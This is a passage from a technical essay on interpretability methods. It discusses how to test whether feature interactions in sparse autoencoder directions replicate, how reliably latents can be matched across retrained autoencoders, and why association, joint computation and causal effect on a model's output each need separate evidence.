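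If a researcher has only saved activations and trains a second model to predict the score from the raw features, fitting noise becomes a problem again. Knockoffs, iLOCO and LENS can all test the second model's interactions. For LENS, the researcher would train two such models on separate inputs. Both would predict the same direction's score, so the researcher would not need to match directions.

To test with LENS or iLOCO whether the interaction would appear again in a newly trained network, the researcher has to retrain the network and then find the matching direction in it. The neuron's index doesn't identify that direction, because neuron 162 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 162 in another.

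Evidence suggests that matching is often unreliable even when only the sparse autoencoder changes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from the same language model and compared their latents with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder directions, which read the activations, and the decoder directions, which rebuild them.

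| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

"Same partner" means both pairings have the same reference latent. A strict match also requires cosine similarities above 0.7 for both directions. These results are for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of the top-k autoencoder.

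Having the same partner is weak evidence of having the same meaning. In one poorly aligned pair, a language model described one latent as responding to the word "average" and its partner as responding to mathematical formatting and code. The percentages may also be higher than independent training runs would give. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both latents have the same index number, which suggests that the autoencoders started from the same initial weights.

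An imperfect match lowers the replication ratio. Suppose both scores have the same variance, their correlation is ρ, and the part of the new score unrelated to the old one does not contribute to the pattern. The ratio is then ρ, even if the network has learned exactly the same interaction. The matched scores of the intensive-care latents described earlier had an average correlation of 0.41. At that correlation, a stable interaction would have a ratio of only 0.41. At a correlation of 0.2, the ratio would fall below the required quarter. A failed replication can therefore mean either an unstable interaction or a poor match.

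Retraining only the autoencoder tests whether the latent is a stable unit of description. It doesn't test the interaction itself, because the language model stays the same and so does the score along a fixed vector w. Retraining the language model as well produces an activation space that doesn't share axes with the original, so comparing cosines between the two is meaningless. One can instead match directions by correlating their scores on shared inputs, but the replication test should then use different inputs, because the matching has already selected for similar behaviour on the shared ones.

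Knockoffs avoid retraining the network, but they require a model of how the raw features vary together. They also require a second model to predict the score, since the original network has no inputs for the knockoffs. This is feasible for 64 columns of patient data but much harder for text, because any combination of words and their knockoffs would have to be as plausible as the original sentence.

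*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* instead used knockoffs to test whether single latents are related to sentiment. Of 512 highly active latents, 129 passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The knockoffs were drawn from a normal distribution, which only roughly approximates latents that are often exactly zero. The test did not cover which words activate each latent or whether those words interact.

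### Three separate claims

"This direction detects fever with low blood pressure" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The features are jointly associated with the score | Recorded inputs and scores |
| The network computes the score from the features jointly | Scores after changing the features |
| The direction affects the network's output | Outputs after changing the activation along the direction |

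In the earlier hospital example, the direction is computed only from the "shock" column, so the claim of joint computation is false even though the claim of joint association is true. Neither result shows whether the direction affects the predicted risk of death, because that depends on the later layers.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, draw similar distinctions for single features. They define separately what it means for a feature to be irrelevant in terms of statistical association, usefulness for prediction, influence on a fitted function, and causal effect. They advise against comparing methods that target different kinds of irrelevance. Their advice applies to the comparison above, because iLOCO measures prediction error while LENS measures the shape of the fitted function.

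The best evidence about effects on the output comes from a study of sparse autoencoder latents. Researchers often select latents whose activity is associated with a behaviour, then edit those latents to try to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that the association generally doesn't determine the effect of the edit. In one of its examples, two activations always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first is perfectly associated with the output, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone has no effect.

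They compared two ways to predict the effect of setting a latent to zero. One fits a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the latent's activation across prompts. The other uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activations and takes one backward pass per prompt. The table gives the share of nonzero effects whose sign each method predicted correctly.

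| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's results are worse than a coin flip partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any latent active only on earlier tokens. Such latents were common in GPT-2 and the Gemma models. The low figures don't mean that associations usually point in the wrong direction.

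The choice of method also affected which latents looked important. For every model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. But gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers raised a latent's activation to five times its observed maximum, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most latents.

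Even if a direction affects the output, the interaction within it may not, because later layers might respond almost entirely to the additive part of the score. One could test this by removing only the interaction. If r is the residual for an input's values of A and B, subtracting r × w/‖w‖² from the activations lowers the score by exactly r. For the AND direction, this changes the score from 1 to 0.75 when both features are present and from 0 to −0.25 when neither is. If the output barely changes, the interaction still belongs in a description of what activates the direction, but the network makes little use of it.
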